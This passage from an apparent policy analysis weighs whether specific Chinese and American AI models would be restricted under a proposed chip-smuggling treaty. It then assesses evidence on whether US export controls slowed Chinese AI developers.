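|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes as written, but not if the treaty exempts chips bought before they needed a licence | DeepSeek's own report and a Hopper match | High on chips and compute, moderate on the purchase date | Very little, since copies have circulated since 2024 and newer models have replaced it |
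| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Probably | A Blackwell match and no reported licence | Fairly high on the starting chips, low on who owned them | Hosts in treaty countries would switch models, and DeepSeek would lose customers there |
| Kimi K3 | Very probably | A match reproduced on a real GB200, and the White House statement | The strongest case among the Blackwell models | More than for V3, because few users can run a model this large themselves |
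| LongCat-2.0 | Depends on whether Chinese chips count | Meituan's statement and no Nvidia trace | Low | Meituan would lose hosts although nobody has shown that it used smuggled chips |
| Composer 2.5 | Only if Kimi K2.5 does | Anysphere and Moonshot both confirm the base model | High on the base, low on how Moonshot got its chips | Anysphere would have to withdraw or rebuild a closed product |

V3 shows that the definition would wrongly treat a lawful buyer of H800s as a smuggler. The drafters should exempt chips that a developer acquired before a licence was required, and make the developer prove the date with invoices. DeepSeek could then keep using its 2,048 old H800s, though they will matter less each year as they age.

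V4-Pro and K3 look alike on paper, but DePue reported a test on a physical chip for K3 and not for V4-Pro. An authority could therefore presume a breach for K3 once a second laboratory had repeated the analysis. For V4-Pro, it should first order the missing test, which is cheap. If Moonshot then proved that it had trained K3 entirely on chips rented in Thailand, K3 would still be restricted, because the treaty covers rented chips. The same evidence could clear Moonshot's supplier under American law, at least as the law stood that summer.

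LongCat-2.0 raises the hardest question about the treaty's purpose. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens passes 10²⁴ FLOP if it has more than about 11 billion active parameters, so LongCat-2.0 probably does. Meituan says it used "AI ASIC superpods", without naming the manufacturer. Huawei's Ascend 910C, one Chinese chip of this type, performs roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 12,800. If Meituan used similar chips, it trained on hardware above the treaty's performance level without a licence from a party.

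Drafters cannot leave inspectors to decide whether such chips count, because the answer depends on the treaty's purpose. A treaty meant to limit computing power should count them, since they can train the same models, but one meant to discourage smuggling should not, since Meituan would have smuggled nothing.

Whether Composer 2.5 is restricted depends on facts about Moonshot that Anysphere may not know. The size test is easy to apply because Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the further training that produced K2.5. It's less clear how Moonshot got any H800s it used. The company was founded in March 2023, so it had only a few months to buy them before the rules changed, and it might have bought them later or rented them. If Moonshot can't show how it got them, Composer 2.5 would be restricted until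 January 2028 under the two-year term suggested earlier.

This is the only case in which a ban could remove the model itself from the market, because Anysphere keeps the weights of Composer 2.5 secret. Most of the loss would fall on Anysphere, an American company, and its customers. Moonshot would lose whatever Anysphere pays it.

### Did the chip controls work?

The best evidence that controls slow Chinese developers is that they say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst who says buyers such as DeepSeek must wait more than a year for the latest Chinese-made chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98 per cent of capacity.

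The November rule seems to have hurt almost at once. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Bankers paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. The Business Times reports that the rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

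Kok and colleagues cite an estimate that overseas data centres supply about 30 per cent of Chinese companies' AI computing power. If a developer lost that share and its work slowed in proportion, a six-month gap between releases would grow to:

6 ÷ (1 − 0.30) ≈ 8.6 months

On the same simple assumption, Moonshot's expected 12 months or more would mean that at least half of its computing power is abroad, which is plausible for a start-up without large data centres of its own. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months.

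But these are forecasts, and existing rentals can continue until February. American developers also tightened their defences against distillation that autumn. One of The Business Times's sources partly blames those defences for the delay to Zhipu's next large model, GLM-5.5, which was already late when the rule took effect. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to say how much of the gap came from a lack of chips.

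The six models that match Blackwell support the opposite reading, that by April 2026 the controls had failed to keep the best chips from four Chinese developers. These companies got access to a generation of chips that the United States had never openly licensed for China, and the clusters may have cost more than half a billion dollars.

That failure is weaker evidence about the new rule than it seems. BIS had restricted shipments of chips but not most rentals, so Moonshot may just have rented the chips for K3, as the law allowed. If V4 really came from a cluster in Inner Mongolia, the failure was worse, because the ban on shipments did cover those chips. The public evidence does not settle which happened.

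The controls may also have sped up Chinese chip-making, and they clearly increased demand for it. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts think the curbs limit access in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop advanced chips. Alibaba announced a new AI chip, the Zhenwu V900, in September. Nvidia had 55 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025, so other suppliers already had nearly half.

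But in late 2026 a lack of manufacturing capacity held the industry back more than a lack of demand. A manufacturer at 98 per cent of capacity cannot turn more orders into many more chips until it builds new factories, and separate American controls restrict the machines it needs. Beijing had also been subsidising chip-making since well before 2022, so the controls did not create that policy, though they may have brought forward some investment.

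China caused part of the shortage itself. Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong, according to a November report that Kok and colleagues cite. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected Chinese companies to have the equivalent of about one million H100s in overseas data centres at the end of 2026. The held-up shipment therefore equalled roughly 60 per cent of the computing power they were expected to have abroad. Beijing evidently cares more about building its own industry than about its developers' next models.

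The evidence suggests that the controls made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers but did not stop them from training strong models. They also gave Beijing another argument for a policy it already had. The controls would probably have slowed the developers more if BIS had covered rentals from the start.

A restriction on the finished models would matter less to Moonshot, which could not serve all its customers in July, than to a company with spare capacity and paying customers abroad. If the treaty counted only American chips, it would also encourage such a company to switch to Chinese chips, as Beijing wants. The company could win back its foreign hosts by training its next model on Chinese chips, as Meituan says it did with LongCat-2.0.
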